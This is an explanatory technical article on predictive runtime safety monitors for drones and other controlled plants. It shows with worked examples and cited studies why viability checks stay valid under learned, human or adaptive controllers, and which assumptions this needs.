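# Why predictive safety monitors remain valid when the controller is adaptive or learned, and the assumptions this requires

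## What does a predictive safety monitor predict?

A predictive safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a machine and repeatedly computes whether the machine could enter a dangerous state within the next few seconds. Unlike an ordinary runtime monitor, which reports a violation after it has happened, a predictive monitor must give a warning while there is still time to act. In geofencing, a typical use, an air traffic authority draws a virtual boundary around the airspace where a drone may fly, and the monitor warns the operator before the drone crosses it. Yoon, Chou and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems and Applications to Geofence Enforcement*, built such a monitor and tried it on data from a drone's test flight.

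Control engineers divide a machine like this in two. The *plant* is the physical system without its controller: for a drone, the aircraft and its physics. The *controller* is whatever chooses the commands, and it may be a conventional program, a neural network or a person with a joystick. Plant and controller together form the *closed loop*. Time moves in steps, and at each step the plant's next state follows from three things:

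x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x(t) is the *state*, the list of numbers that describes the plant at step t, such as a drone's position and velocity. The *control input* u(t) is the controller's command. The *disturbance* w(t) is every influence on the plant that the controller does not choose, including wind and errors in the model f. Yoon and colleagues treat both, along with GPS error, as disturbances.

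The monitor's designer must also set some limits. The set U contains the permitted inputs, usually those the actuators can deliver. The *disturbance set* W contains the disturbance values the designer assumes are possible. The *safe set* S contains the states the system is allowed to be in, and the *horizon* T is how far ahead the monitor predicts. Yoon and colleagues used steps of 0.4 seconds and horizons of roughly 5 to 20 seconds. The *reachable set* contains every state the system could occupy at a given future time under these assumptions, and the monitor compares it with S.

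Checking only whether the present state lies in S would not do. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, and no amount of braking will save it. (They call S the "constraint set" and keep the name "safe set" for states from which the system will go on obeying the constraint, so the same words can mean different things in different papers.)

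A monitor on its own only warns. A monitor combined with a means of overriding the controller is called a *safety filter*, and it may use the same prediction. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident that involved both a warning and an override. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", to no effect. A newer system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, then took over the controls, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

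### Three meanings of "will it stay safe?"

Whether a machine will stay safe can mean at least three things, depending on what is assumed about future control inputs. Here **u** denotes a sequence of inputs u(0), …, u(T−1), each taken from U, and **w** denotes a sequence of disturbances, each taken from W.

Question A is whether this particular closed loop will stay safe. The controller is a known rule π that turns each state into an input, and the answer is yes if no permitted disturbance can push the resulting motion out of S:

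for all **w**: x(t) ∈ S for t = 1, …, T, where u(t) = π(x(t)).

Question B is whether some permitted control keeps the plant safe whatever the disturbance does:

there exists **u** such that, for all **w**: x(t) ∈ S for t = 1, …, T.

Question C is whether every permitted control is safe, including the most reckless:

for all **u** and all **w**: x(t) ∈ S for t = 1, …, T.

Only question A includes the rule π. A monitor for B or C is *controller-oblivious*, meaning it does not model how the controller will choose its future inputs, though it may read the controller's current command. Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems*, built their monitor around question B and called a state that passes the test "controllable", though the more usual word is *viable*. Yoon and colleagues later made the question probabilistic by requiring that some control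 keep the drone inside the fence at a chosen future time with a probability of at least θ, where θ is close to 1.

In question B, the control sequence is fixed before the wind is known, so it must work for every wind that W allows. For example, a drone might hover midway between two fences 40 m apart, in wind that can accelerate it by 0.5 m/s² in either direction. In ten seconds, a steady wind of that strength moves it 25 m. For any fixed control sequence, the end points under the two opposite winds are 50 m apart, so at least one of them is outside the fences. The answer to question B is therefore no, even though a controller that corrected the drift as it arose could easily hold the drone in place.

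Reversing the order, so that for every disturbance there exists a control, errs the other way because it lets the control depend on the wind's entire future course, which no real controller knows. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, found the literature inconsistent enough on this point that they put the quantifiers into the names of their sets. They fix the input first and let the disturbance react, reasoning that a real controller commits to its input at the start of each time step. Their set of states to avoid contains exactly those that fail B, meaning that for every input, some disturbance brings the plant into the unsafe region.

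### A drone and a fence

The three answers can differ widely even in a simple example. A drone is 30 m from a straight fence and flies directly at it at 8 m/s. Its controller can command any acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s², where positive is towards the fence, and wind adds at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction.

For question C, the worst case is full acceleration with the strongest tailwind, a total of 2.5 m/s². The drone then covers 8t + ½ × 2.5 × t² metres in t seconds, which is 21 m after 2 seconds and 35.25 m after 3 seconds. It reaches the fence after about 2.65 seconds, so every permitted control is safe over a 2-second horizon, but some are unsafe over a 3-second horizon.

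For question B, the best control is the hardest braking. The worst wind reduces the deceleration from 2 m/s² to 1.5 m/s², so the drone stops in 8²/(2 × 1.5) = 21.3 m. If the same command continues after the stop, the drone backs away from the fence, so this one sequence works against every permitted wind and over any horizon. The state is viable, with 8.7 m to spare. At a steady 8 m/s, the drone uses up that margin in about 1.1 seconds, and after that even full braking might not be enough.

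Question A can't be answered without specifying the controller. Suppose the autopilot is heading for a waypoint beyond the fence and commands no acceleration. The drone crosses the fence after 3.4 seconds with the strongest permitted tailwind and after 4.3 seconds with the strongest permitted headwind, so over 6 seconds the answer is no in any permitted wind. If the autopilot instead started full braking at this moment, the answer would be yes for the same drone, fence and weather.

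| Horizon | A: this closed loop (autopilot bound for the far waypoint) | B: some permitted control | C: every permitted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 s | safe | safe | not safe |
| 6 s | not safe | safe | not safe |

If the answer to C is yes, the answer to A is also yes for any controller that uses only permitted inputs, because the controller's choices are among those already checked. A yes to B does not guarantee a yes to A. In the bottom row, for example, the drone could be saved but will cross anyway.

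### Why question A is hard for learned and adaptive controllers

Most people have Question A in mind, and Hobbs and colleagues treat safety itself as a property of the closed loop, undefined without a controller. But obtaining π and computing with it can both be difficult. A manufacturer may keep an autopilot's code secret, and nobody can write a formula for a human pilot's behavior. Engineers can inspect a neural network's weights, but they can't tell from the weights where the network will steer.

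To find out, a tool has to pass a set of states through the network, because the wind could have put the drone in any of them. It then passes the resulting control inputs through the plant model and repeats both steps up to the horizon. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used tool for proving bounds on a network's outputs, states that computing these sets exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear plants and neural controllers. Tools therefore compute a somewhat larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one. The excess carries over to later steps and can grow until the computed set touches a fence that the drone would never have reached.

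Prediction also has theoretical limits. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) recalls that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single pass through a common type of network can produce an output in a given region, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. The paper then proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether the closed loop ever reaches a given state. The proof uses a trivial plant, whose next state is just the controller's output, and a network that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a minimal model of a general-purpose computer. Running the loop then runs the machine's program, and the loop reaches a certain state only if the program halts, which is undecidable in general. The proof needs an unlimited horizon, so a monitor that looks a few seconds ahead is limited by computation time rather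 than by undecidability.

Computation time has become less of an obstacle. In 2019, Yoon and colleagues judged that rapidly analyzing their drone's closed loop was beyond even the most sophisticated tools. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) still describes existing tools as often too conservative or too slow for use during operation, but it presents a method that runs many reachability calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. Shen and Chou used the method for online planning in quadrotor and object-pushing tasks, and evaluated it on systems of up to 72 dimensions. The method requires access to the network and a model of the dynamics, and they also train their networks to keep the reachable sets small. An autopilot bought from a third party comes with neither that access nor that training.

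Faster hardware helps less when the controller keeps adapting, because an answer to question A applies to only one particular π. If the controller updates its weights in flight, the rule it follows three seconds from now may differ from the one the tool analysed. Either the tool must repeat the analysis after every update, with each result covering only the time until the next one, or the model must include the learning procedure and the data it will receive. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, argue more generally that the same complexity that makes learned controllers useful also limits confidence in them.

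One can try to answer A without π by extrapolating from the recent trajectory. The crudest version, time-to-collision, assumes that the vehicle keeps its present velocity, which gives the example drone 30/8 = 3.75 seconds. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) fit a higher-degree polynomial to the last few observed states, which predicts smooth turns better. Their bound on the prediction error assumes that the plant's dynamics and the controller are both smooth functions, but an autopilot that has just received a new waypoint may be far from smooth.

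### What "valid" means

Questions B and C avoid these difficulties because π does not appear in them. A monitor's verdict is *valid* if it is true whenever the stated assumptions are true, whichever controller is running. The assumptions are that the plant follows the model f, that the monitor knows the current state (exactly or to within a stated error), that inputs stay in U, and that disturbances stay in W. Under these assumptions, the controller may be a neural network or a human, and it may change while running.

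Checking viability is narrower than predicting what will happen. A monitor can correctly judge the drone viable even while its autopilot makes for the far waypoint, because braking would still save it. In practice, the guarantee also tends to cover only verdicts of "viable". Chen and Sankaranarayanan, and Yoon and colleagues, both compute a condition that guarantees viability when it holds, but a state that fails the condition may still be viable. An alarm from such a monitor therefore means that the calculation found no proof of viability, and does not prove that the drone is lost.

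Validity also depends on the assumptions, and the limits in U are easy to overlook. Yoon and colleagues set theirs at ±2 m/s², the same as the example drone's, based on the accelerations in their flight data. Limits set this way reflect how one autopilot flew at least as much as what the aircraft can do. Suppose a new autopilot can command 4 m/s². Under the old limits, the example drone covers at most 27.8 m in 2.5 seconds, and a monitor for question C reports that every control is safe. The new autopilot could take it 34 m, through the fence. This mistake would not invalidate a monitor for question B, since stronger actuators only add ways to stay safe. Its all-clear fails when the actuators are weaker than assumed. If a heavy payload cuts the available braking to 1.5 m/s², the worst wind reduces it to 1.0 m/s², and the drone needs 32 m to stop.

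## Why can the controller be left out of the calculation?

Question B does not contain π, so a monitor can in principle answer it without knowing anything about the controller. Answering it in time is harder, because there are infinitely many permitted control sequences and each one has to work against infinitely many winds. Chen and Sankaranarayanan found a shortcut for plants that obey linear equations, and Yoon and colleagues extended it to random disturbances. In the 2017 tests, on simulated plants with up to five state variables, checks took about 0.5 to 7 milliseconds on average.

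### The future state is a sum

A linear plant moves from one step to the next by the rule

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + C w(t)

where A, B and C are fixed matrices. A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how the inputs change it, and C how the disturbances change it. Applying the rule twice gives

x(2) = A²x(0) + [AB u(0) + B u(1)] + [AC w(0) + C w(1)]

Each further step multiplies everything so far by A and adds one new input term and one new disturbance term. No term ever multiplies an input by a disturbance. After N steps the state is therefore

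x(N) = A_N x(0) + B_N v + C_N z

Here v is the control sequence u(0), …, u(N−1) written as one column, and z is the disturbance sequence written the same way. A_N is A^N, B_N is the row of blocks [A^(N−1)B … AB B], and C_N has the same pattern with C in place of B. Yoon and colleagues prove the formula by induction, using only the step described above.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan model a continuously changing plant with a differential equation. They assume that the controller holds each input constant for δ seconds, as digital controllers usually do. Solving the equation over one interval gives the same three-part sum. The disturbance may vary within the interval, so they enclose its total effect over that interval in a box.

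For the drone flying at the fence, take steps of one second and let x be its distance from the starting point. After three seconds it has travelled

24 + [2.5 u(0) + 1.5 u(1) + 0.5 u(2)] + [2.5 w(0) + 1.5 w(1) + 0.5 w(2)] metres.

The 24 is the distance in metres that the drone covers in three seconds at 8 m/s. Accelerating at 1 m/s² during the first second adds half a metre in that second and leaves the drone 1 m/s faster for the other two, which adds 2.5 m in total. The same acceleration in the last second adds only half a metre.

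The equation contains the values of the inputs, not the rule that produced them. A neural network with a billion weights sends the plant one number per actuator per step, as does a person using a joystick. If the controller reacts to the wind, u(1) will depend on w(0), but the sum remains correct whatever values they take.

### Taking the wind out of the safe set

At step N, Question B is now whether there is a permitted v such that A_N x(0) + B_N v + C_N z lies in S for every permitted z. Requiring this for every z is awkward, but because the disturbance enters only by addition, the monitor can account for it before considering any control.

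Let E be the set of all displacements C_N z that the permitted disturbances can cause. The *Minkowski difference* of S and E, written S ⊖ E, contains the points that stay in S whichever displacement from E is added to them:

S ⊖ E = {s : s + e ∈ S for every e ∈ E}

By this definition, a control sequence v is safe against every disturbance exactly when

A_N x(0) + B_N v ∈ S ⊖ E

So far, the calculation has accounted for the wind exactly, by shrinking the safe set. In the drone example, winds of up to 0.5 m/s² can shift the position at three seconds by at most 0.5 × (2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 2.25 m. The monitor can therefore move the fence from 30 m to 27.75 m and then calculate as if there were no wind.

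Sometimes S ⊖ E is empty. This happens for the hovering drone of the previous section, because no point stays between the fences under displacements of both +25 and −25 m. The answer to question B is then no, whatever the controls are.

When S has flat sides, computing the difference is easy. Each side is an inequality p·x ≤ q, where p is the direction pointing out through that side, and the monitor moves the side inwards by the furthest that any disturbance can push in that direction:

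p·x ≤ q − Δ, where Δ is the maximum of p·e over all e in E

The general statement in Yoon and colleagues' paper (Lemma 6) uses the minimum here instead of the maximum. For wind of equal strength in both directions, the minimum is −2.25 m, so subtracting it would move the drone's fence out to 32.25 m and make the monitor more permissive as the wind got stronger. The preceding lemma writes the side as a·x ≥ b, for which the minimum is correct. A sign was apparently lost when the inequality was reversed. The error does not affect the paper's geofence test, which uses the ≥ form. The same formula appears with the maximum in Wetzlinger and Althoff, in Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano's *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024), and in Wang and Axehill's *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026).

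All of this shrinking can happen before the flight. S, C_N and the disturbance set do not depend on where the drone is, so the designer computes S ⊖ E once and stores it.

### Finding a control that works

During operation, the monitor receives the current state x(0) and the current command u(0) and substitutes their values into the calculation. The later commands u(1), …, u(N−1) are not yet known, so the monitor treats them as free variables, limited only by what the actuators can deliver. It then checks whether at least one choice of these variables puts A_N x(0) + B_N v inside the shrunken safe set.

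If S has flat sides and each input has a lower and an upper limit, every condition is a linear inequality in the unknown inputs. Finding inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities is a *linear program*, which existing solvers can handle quickly and reliably. Any solution is a control sequence that would keep the plant safe at step N. If no solution exists, the monitor raises an alarm.

With a single flat boundary, as in most geofencing, the monitor doesn't even need the solver. Each future input changes the drone's distance from the fence in proportion to a fixed coefficient, regardless of the other inputs. The best sequence therefore sets each input to whichever limit helps most, and the monitor only has to add up the effects of these inputs. Yoon and colleagues prove that this sum passes the check exactly when some permitted sequence does.

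Suppose the drone is now 22 m from the fence, still flying at it at 8 m/s. It can just about stop, since full braking in the worst wind takes 21.3 m. For the position after five seconds, the terms are:

- 40 m from the present speed
- 4.5 u(0) from the present command, held for one second
- −16 m from full braking in the four seconds after that
- up to 6.25 m from the wind

The total must not exceed 22 m, so 30.25 + 4.5 u(0) ≤ 22, which means that u(0) must be −1.84 m/s² or lower. The monitor has turned a question about the next five seconds into a limit on the command being given now. Yoon and colleagues call the set of acceptable present commands a *control envelope*. Repeating the sum for other whole numbers of seconds gives weaker limits, so the fifth second decides. (The drone's closest approach falls between the fifth and sixth seconds, and a designer who allowed for that would require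 −1.87. Shorter steps reduce this error.)

The choice of N also matters because both papers define viability only by the state at the end of the horizon, so a single check can miss an earlier violation. Checking only the tenth second would accept a command of −1 m/s² from this drone now, even though in the worst wind the drone would cross the fence after about 3.6 seconds, turn round under full braking, and be back inside after about 8.5 seconds. Chen and Sankaranarayanan therefore keep a "watch list" of predictions, one for each of the next N steps, and Yoon and colleagues run N monitors in parallel, each with its own horizon.

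That leaves a small gap, because each check may succeed with a different control sequence. Putting the inequalities for all N steps into one linear program with one shared v closes the gap and answers question B exactly as the previous section stated it, at the sampled times. For a drone and a single fence, the gap does not arise, because full braking is the best choice at every horizon.

### The same subtraction answers question C

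If every permitted control must be safe, the monitor has to treat future inputs like wind and subtract their full reach from the safe set as well. From the original 30 m, the three-second fence moves in by 2.25 m for the wind and by another 2 × 4.5 = 9 m for the inputs, to 18.75 m. The drone's 24 m is past that, which agrees with the "not safe" in the earlier table.

Asking whether every admissible input keeps the system safe also leaves out the controller, but this condition becomes very demanding as the horizon grows. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) treats a patrolling robot's navigation software as a black box and checks whether the robot's state lies in a precomputed set. The paper defines this set by requiring that every admissible input keep the robot inside it. In its worked example, the workspace is 3.5 m wide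 and the robot can move 0.6 m per step in any direction. Even from the centre line, three steps straight towards the edge carry the robot 1.8 m and out of the workspace. No region there can be safe forever under every input, so the definition, taken literally, gives an empty set. For long horizons, the only useful question is usually whether some admissible input keeps the system safe.

### A worked example

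Chen and Sankaranarayanan illustrate their method on a plant with a single state variable:

dx/dt = −x + u + d

The input u lies between 0 and 2, the disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5, and x must stay between 4.71 and 5. The controller holds each input for 0.02 seconds, and the monitor looks three steps ahead, to t = 0.06. Solving the equation over three steps gives, with the paper's rounding,

x(0.06) = 0.9418 x(0) + 0.0190 u₁ + 0.0194 u₂ + 0.0198 u₃ + (disturbance of at most ±0.0294)

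At the start, x is 5 and the controller's first input is 0. The known part is 0.9418 × 5 = 4.7090. The disturbance widens this to a range from 4.6796 to 4.7384, and the lower end is below the safe limit of 4.71.

The remaining inputs must add at least 4.71 − 4.6796 = 0.0304 and at most 5 − 4.7384 = 0.2616. (The paper misprints 4.7384 as 4.7284 and so gets an upper limit of 0.2716.) Since u₂ and u₃ can each be anything from 0 to 2, together they can add anything from 0 to 0.0784. The ranges overlap, so the state is viable. An input of 0.78 in both remaining steps would be enough.

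At the second step the monitor measures x = 4.9 and reads an input of 1.5. It replaces the corresponding unknowns with these values and repeats the calculation. The actual input was well above 0.78, and the required contribution from u₃ now ranges from −0.0072 to 0.2432. Because the lower limit is negative, even an input of 0 is enough.

For the third step, the paper assumes a measured state of 4.8, but under its own model, a plant starting from 4.9 with an input of 1.5 can only reach values between about 4.823 and 4.843. If we use 4.83 instead and keep the paper's third input of 1, no unknown inputs remain, and the monitor only checks that the whole predicted range is safe.

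| Time | Measured x | Present input | Predicted x(0.06) before later inputs | Later inputs must add | Later inputs can add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.6796 to 4.7384 | 0.0304 to 0.2616 | 0 to 0.0784 | viable |
| 0.02 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 4.7172 to 4.7568 | −0.0072 to 0.2432 | 0 to 0.0396 | viable, whatever the last input |
| 0.04 | 4.83 | 1 | 4.7442 to 4.7642 | – | – | safe at 0.06 |

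All three verdicts concern only t = 0.06. The plant will soon leave the safe range whatever the controller does, because u and d must add up to 4.71 to hold x steady at 4.71, and their largest permitted sum is 2.5. A monitor that predicted four steps ahead would have raised an alarm at the start, because with a first input of 0 followed by three inputs of 2, the worst disturbance brings x down to 4.694 at t = 0.08.

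### When the disturbances are random

A hard limit on the wind is often unrealistic. Yoon and colleagues model each disturbance as a normally distributed random variable, which has no upper limit, so shrinking the safe set to allow for every possible gust would leave nothing.

They therefore turn to the probabilistic form of question B mentioned earlier. A state is *θ-viable* at step N if some permitted control sequence v gives

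P(x(N) ∈ S) ≥ θ

where θ is a chosen probability such as 0.99. Checking this directly means integrating a probability distribution over many dimensions for every candidate v, which is too slow for use in flight. Their solution is to choose a set Z_θ that contains the entire disturbance sequence z with probability at least θ, and then to run the ordinary check from above with Z_θ as if it contained every possible disturbance.

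The proof that this works is short. Suppose the check succeeds and finds a sequence v. Whenever z falls in Z_θ, v keeps x(N) in S. So

P(x(N) ∈ S) ≥ P(z ∈ Z_θ) ≥ θ

Disturbances outside Z_θ may cause a violation, but they cannot reduce the probability of safety below θ, and any that don't cause one add to it.

Z_θ must contain the whole disturbance sequence, and a designer can easily get this wrong by considering each step separately. If a range holds each gust with probability 0.99 and the gusts are independent, the probability that it holds all 20 gusts is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Yoon and colleagues give an example formula for such a set, but it describes the disturbance vector of a single step. The proof requires applying the formula to the stacked vector z, which has N times as many dimensions and needs a correspondingly larger set.

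This difficulty disappears with a single flat boundary, because only the wind's total effect in one direction matters. That effect is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The monitor needs only an interval from −M to M that contains the total effect with probability θ. It can also calculate the largest θ that the available margin supports, and so report a degree of risk instead of a yes or no.

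The drone 22 m from the fence, with a present command of −1 m/s², failed the worst-case test. Suppose the wind's push in each second is independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25 m/s². If full braking follows the present command, the drone will be at 19.5 m after five seconds in still air, 2.5 m short of the fence. The wind's total effect has a standard deviation of about 1.6 m, so it stays within ±2.5 m with probability 0.88. The monitor can therefore certify θ = 0.88 for the fifth second.

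The true probability is higher, about 0.94, because the interval also excludes strong winds that blow the drone harmlessly away from the fence. The method typically underestimates the probability in this way, and a different choice of Z_θ might have certified a higher value.

### One plan, or a plan that responds

The check looks for one fixed sequence, so some of its alarms are unnecessary, as with the hovering drone. A "viable" verdict still holds, because a controller that corrects for the wind could also follow the fixed sequence.

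A monitor can allow for corrections and still leave out the controller. Vinod and colleagues study the *robust controllable set*, which contains the states from which a controller can stay safe by choosing an input at each step, before that step's disturbance but after seeing the results of all earlier ones. One computes it backwards from the last step:

1. Take the set of acceptable states at the next step and shrink it by the effect of one step of disturbance.
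2. Enlarge the result by everything that one step of control can correct.
3. Work out through A which present states lead there, and keep only those that are themselves safe.
4. Repeat for the step before.

The fixed-sequence check subtracts all ten seconds of wind before it accounts for the controls. Here, each step subtracts only that step's wind, and the controls can compensate before the next subtraction. The hovering drone passes easily because its actuators are four times as strong as the wind. Step 3 also ensures that the plant is safe at every step, not only the last.

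Leaving out the controller makes the calculation more complicated, since the sets gain more sides as the recursion goes on. Vinod and colleagues use approximations that may leave out some good states but never include a bad one. With these they computed a 20-step set for a plant with 100 state variables in under 15 seconds. That is too slow to repeat several times a second, but a monitor could store the set and check only whether the current state lies in it.

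### How much depends on the plant being linear?

Question B leaves out the controller for any plant, linear or not, because the definition of viability refers only to f, U, W and S. Linearity makes the answer quick to compute. In a nonlinear plant, the effect of a gust may depend on the drone's speed, which depends on the inputs. The monitor then can't subtract the wind once, in advance, and search for a control as if the air were still.

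The search also becomes less reliable. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of two ways of choosing control inputs, notes that solvers for nonlinear problems generally cannot guarantee finding even a feasible solution, and that their running time often has no known limit. When such a solver finds no solution, there may be no safe control, or the solver may have missed one.

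Many designers prefer to keep the linear model and count its errors as part of the disturbance, as Yoon and colleagues do. A less accurate model then means a larger disturbance set, a smaller S ⊖ E and more alarms. Yoon and colleagues also found that the errors persist from one step to the next, so they added the last four values of each error to the state, which then had 30 numbers: three for position, three for velocity and 24 for recent errors.

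### Same state, same command, same verdict

The monitor's verdict depends mostly on quantities that are fixed before the flight: the matrices A, B and C, the actuator limits, the disturbance set or distribution, the safe set and the horizon. Only the current state and the current command change during the flight. If two controllers put the plant in the same state and give the same command, the verdict is the same because the calculation has the same inputs.

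Suppose three copies of the drone are 22 m from the fence and flying toward it at 8 m/s. A neural network steers the first, a human pilot steers the second, and an adaptive controller that revises its own settings ten times a second steers the third. The monitor classifies all three as viable if each is now braking at 1.9 m/s², but raises an alarm for all three if each is braking at only 1 m/s².

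The three drones may behave quite differently next. The network might keep braking while the pilot lets go of the stick. The verdict was only that braking would work, which was true of all three drones at that moment because it follows from their speed, their distance from the fence and the strength of their actuators. A second later, the monitor computes new verdicts from the new states and commands.

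For the same reason, the argument still holds when the controller learns during operation. An update to the controller's weights changes which inputs it will choose from U. The calculation already allows for every sequence in U, and the update does not change which sequences are available or what effect they have. The update can arrive in the middle of the horizon, and the engineers do not have to know about it.

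The boundary between viable and non-viable states can be determined before any controller exists. Wetzlinger and Althoff compute the set of states to avoid by enlarging the unsafe region to account for every possible disturbance, shrinking it to account for every possible input, and propagating the result backward in time through the plant's own dynamics.

Other branches of the field also separate the controller from the calculation, but by different methods. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses formal logic instead of matrices. An engineer first proves that a range of control decisions is safe, and a technique called ModelPlex then derives from the proof a formula that relates the values before a decision to the values after it. In a simple case, the formula requires that the position still be above zero after one control period at the new velocity.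 The program that checks a neural network's decision uses only these values, so it can treat the network as a black box.

The separation depends on which components the designer assigns to the plant and which to the controller. Yoon and colleagues take the drone's accelerations as the inputs, so whatever turns a desired acceleration into motor speeds belongs to their plant. If a software update replaces only the part that decides where to fly, the matrices A, B and C stay the same. If it also changes how the motors respond, the matrices may no longer describe the aircraft, and the old and new verdicts both lack a proof until someone refits the model.

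## What can go wrong after the monitor says a state is viable?

A controller might not use the safe inputs that make a state viable, so the monitor can miss an approaching violation. Yoon and colleagues list this as a drawback of their method. They also describe the opposite error, in which the monitor raises an alarm but no violation follows. This can happen when the wind is milder than the monitor had to allow for.

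### How much warning does an alarm give?

Suppose the example drone's autopilot keeps flying toward the fence at 8 m/s. The monitor raises an alarm when 21.3 m remain, and the drone crosses the fence 2.7 seconds later. In still air, the drone needs only 16 m to stop, so an operator who braked within 0.7 seconds of the alarm would stop it before the fence.

The warning is this long because the drone is fast. At speed v, it needs v²/3 metres to stop in the worst wind, a distance it covers in v/3 seconds at constant speed. A drone drifting towards the fence at 0.5 m/s would lose viability less than 0.2 seconds before crossing.

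Chen and Sankaranarayanan prove that, under any controller, the monitor raises an alert at least one step before every violation from the second time step onwards. One of the predictions it checks is always for the next step. The state and the command are already known, so only the disturbance is uncertain, and the predicted range contains every state that a permitted disturbance could produce. If the plant is unsafe one step later, the range included that unsafe state. It was therefore not entirely inside the safe set, and the monitor raised an alert.

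The theorem holds only if the disturbances stay within their assumed limits, and it guarantees nothing earlier than that last step. In the 2017 tests, a step lasted 0.02 or 0.05 seconds, which might be long enough for an automatic override to act but is too short for a person.

### Alarms with no violation after them

Chen and Sankaranarayanan argue that an alert without a violation is a "near miss", since a worse disturbance could have made the plant unsafe. That describes a drone that brakes too late and stops just short of the fence because the air happens to be still, but not the drone hovering midway between two fences, where the alarm occurs only because the monitor searches for a fixed control sequence.

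For the same reason, Yoon and colleagues claim too much when they write that no controller can guarantee safety with probability above θ from a state that is not viable. Their formal definition excludes controllers that respond to the wind.

### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

A "viable" verdict can also be true but useless if the monitor checks only the end of the horizon and so misses earlier violations. If the drone is 10 m from the fence and still flying toward it at 8 m/s, nothing can keep it inside, because it needs 12.8 m to stop even with the strongest permitted headwind helping the brakes.

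For the check ten seconds ahead, full braking in the worst wind gives a net deceleration of 1.5 m/s², so after t seconds the drone is 8t − 0.75t² metres from where it started. It crosses the fence after about 1.4 seconds, turns round 11.3 m beyond it, and comes back inside after about 9.2 seconds. At ten seconds it is 5 m from its starting point and 5 m inside the fence. The monitor therefore reports that the state is viable, which is correct by the end-time definition.

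Yoon and colleagues met this effect in their flight data, where the monitor inferred that the aircraft had a way to get back inside the geofence within the horizon. Their parallel monitors catch most such cases. With 30 of them, spaced 0.4 seconds apart as in the tests, the results for this drone would be:

| Monitor looks ahead | Result, if the drone is already braking fully |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.2 s | viable, because the drone has not reached the fence yet |
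| 1.6 to 9.2 s | alarm |
| 9.6 to 12 s | viable, because the drone could be back inside |

An alarm from any one of these monitors is enough. The most sensitive horizon is close to the drone's stopping time, which is 5.3 seconds at 8 m/s and 2 seconds at 3 m/s, so a designer can't pick a single best horizon in advance. Over the longest horizon, 12 seconds, full braking would reverse the drone and carry it back past its starting point, so at 8 m/s that monitor would never raise an alarm while the drone was inside the fence.

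Each of these checks may still rely on a different control plan, which is harmless for a single fixed fence but not if the permitted area changes with time. Suppose a drone hovers in still air and must be at least 10 m west of its starting point five seconds from now and at least 10 m east of it eight seconds from now. With accelerations of up to 2 m/s², it can meet either requirement, so both checks pass, but it can't meet both. If it is 10 m west at five seconds, it can be at most 1.9 m east at eight seconds.

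*Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) closes this gap by checking the whole requirement at once. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements with time limits, such as "always stay in this region for the next ten seconds" or "reach that region within fifteen". The monitor classifies the motion so far as "feasible" only if a single control sequence can satisfy every remaining part of the requirement. For an "always" requirement, that sequence must keep the plant in the region at every step. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends this single-sequence test to requirements in which one timed condition is nested inside another.

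Yu and colleagues do the most demanding computation before the system runs. For each step, they compute the set of states from which the system can still satisfy the rest of the requirement. This lets them handle nonlinear plants. However, their model has no disturbances, so a "feasible" verdict means that a plan would work if the plant followed the model exactly, and a disturbance such as wind could still make that plan fail.

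### The simulated tests of 2017

Chen and Sankaranarayanan tested their monitor on seven simulated systems, with three tests per system and 100 runs per test. The monitor predicted 0.2 to 0.5 seconds ahead, which was 20 steps for the aircraft-pitch system and 10 for the others.

The three tests followed a pattern. In the first, disturbances were small, and all 100 runs of every system finished with no alert and no violation. In the second, the disturbances were two to five times as large and the limits on the inputs stayed the same. These are the results of the second tests:

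| System | Disturbance range, first test → second test | Violation, with an alert before the last step | Violation, with one step of warning | Alert but no violation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | ±0.1 → ±0.5 | 15 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Motor speed | ±0.2 → ±0.5 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 82 |
| Inverted pendulum | ±0.5 → ±1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Aircraft pitch | ±0.1 → ±0.2 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 80 |
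| Ball and beam | ±4 → ±8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| F-16 | ±0.1 → ±0.2 | 63 | 0 | 35 | 2 |
| Suspension | ±0.2 → ±1 | 64 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Altogether, 342 runs produced an alert, and 163 of those, just under half, ended in a violation. No violation came without an alert. The theorem guarantees this as long as the disturbances stay in the assumed range, which the experimenter can ensure in a simulation.

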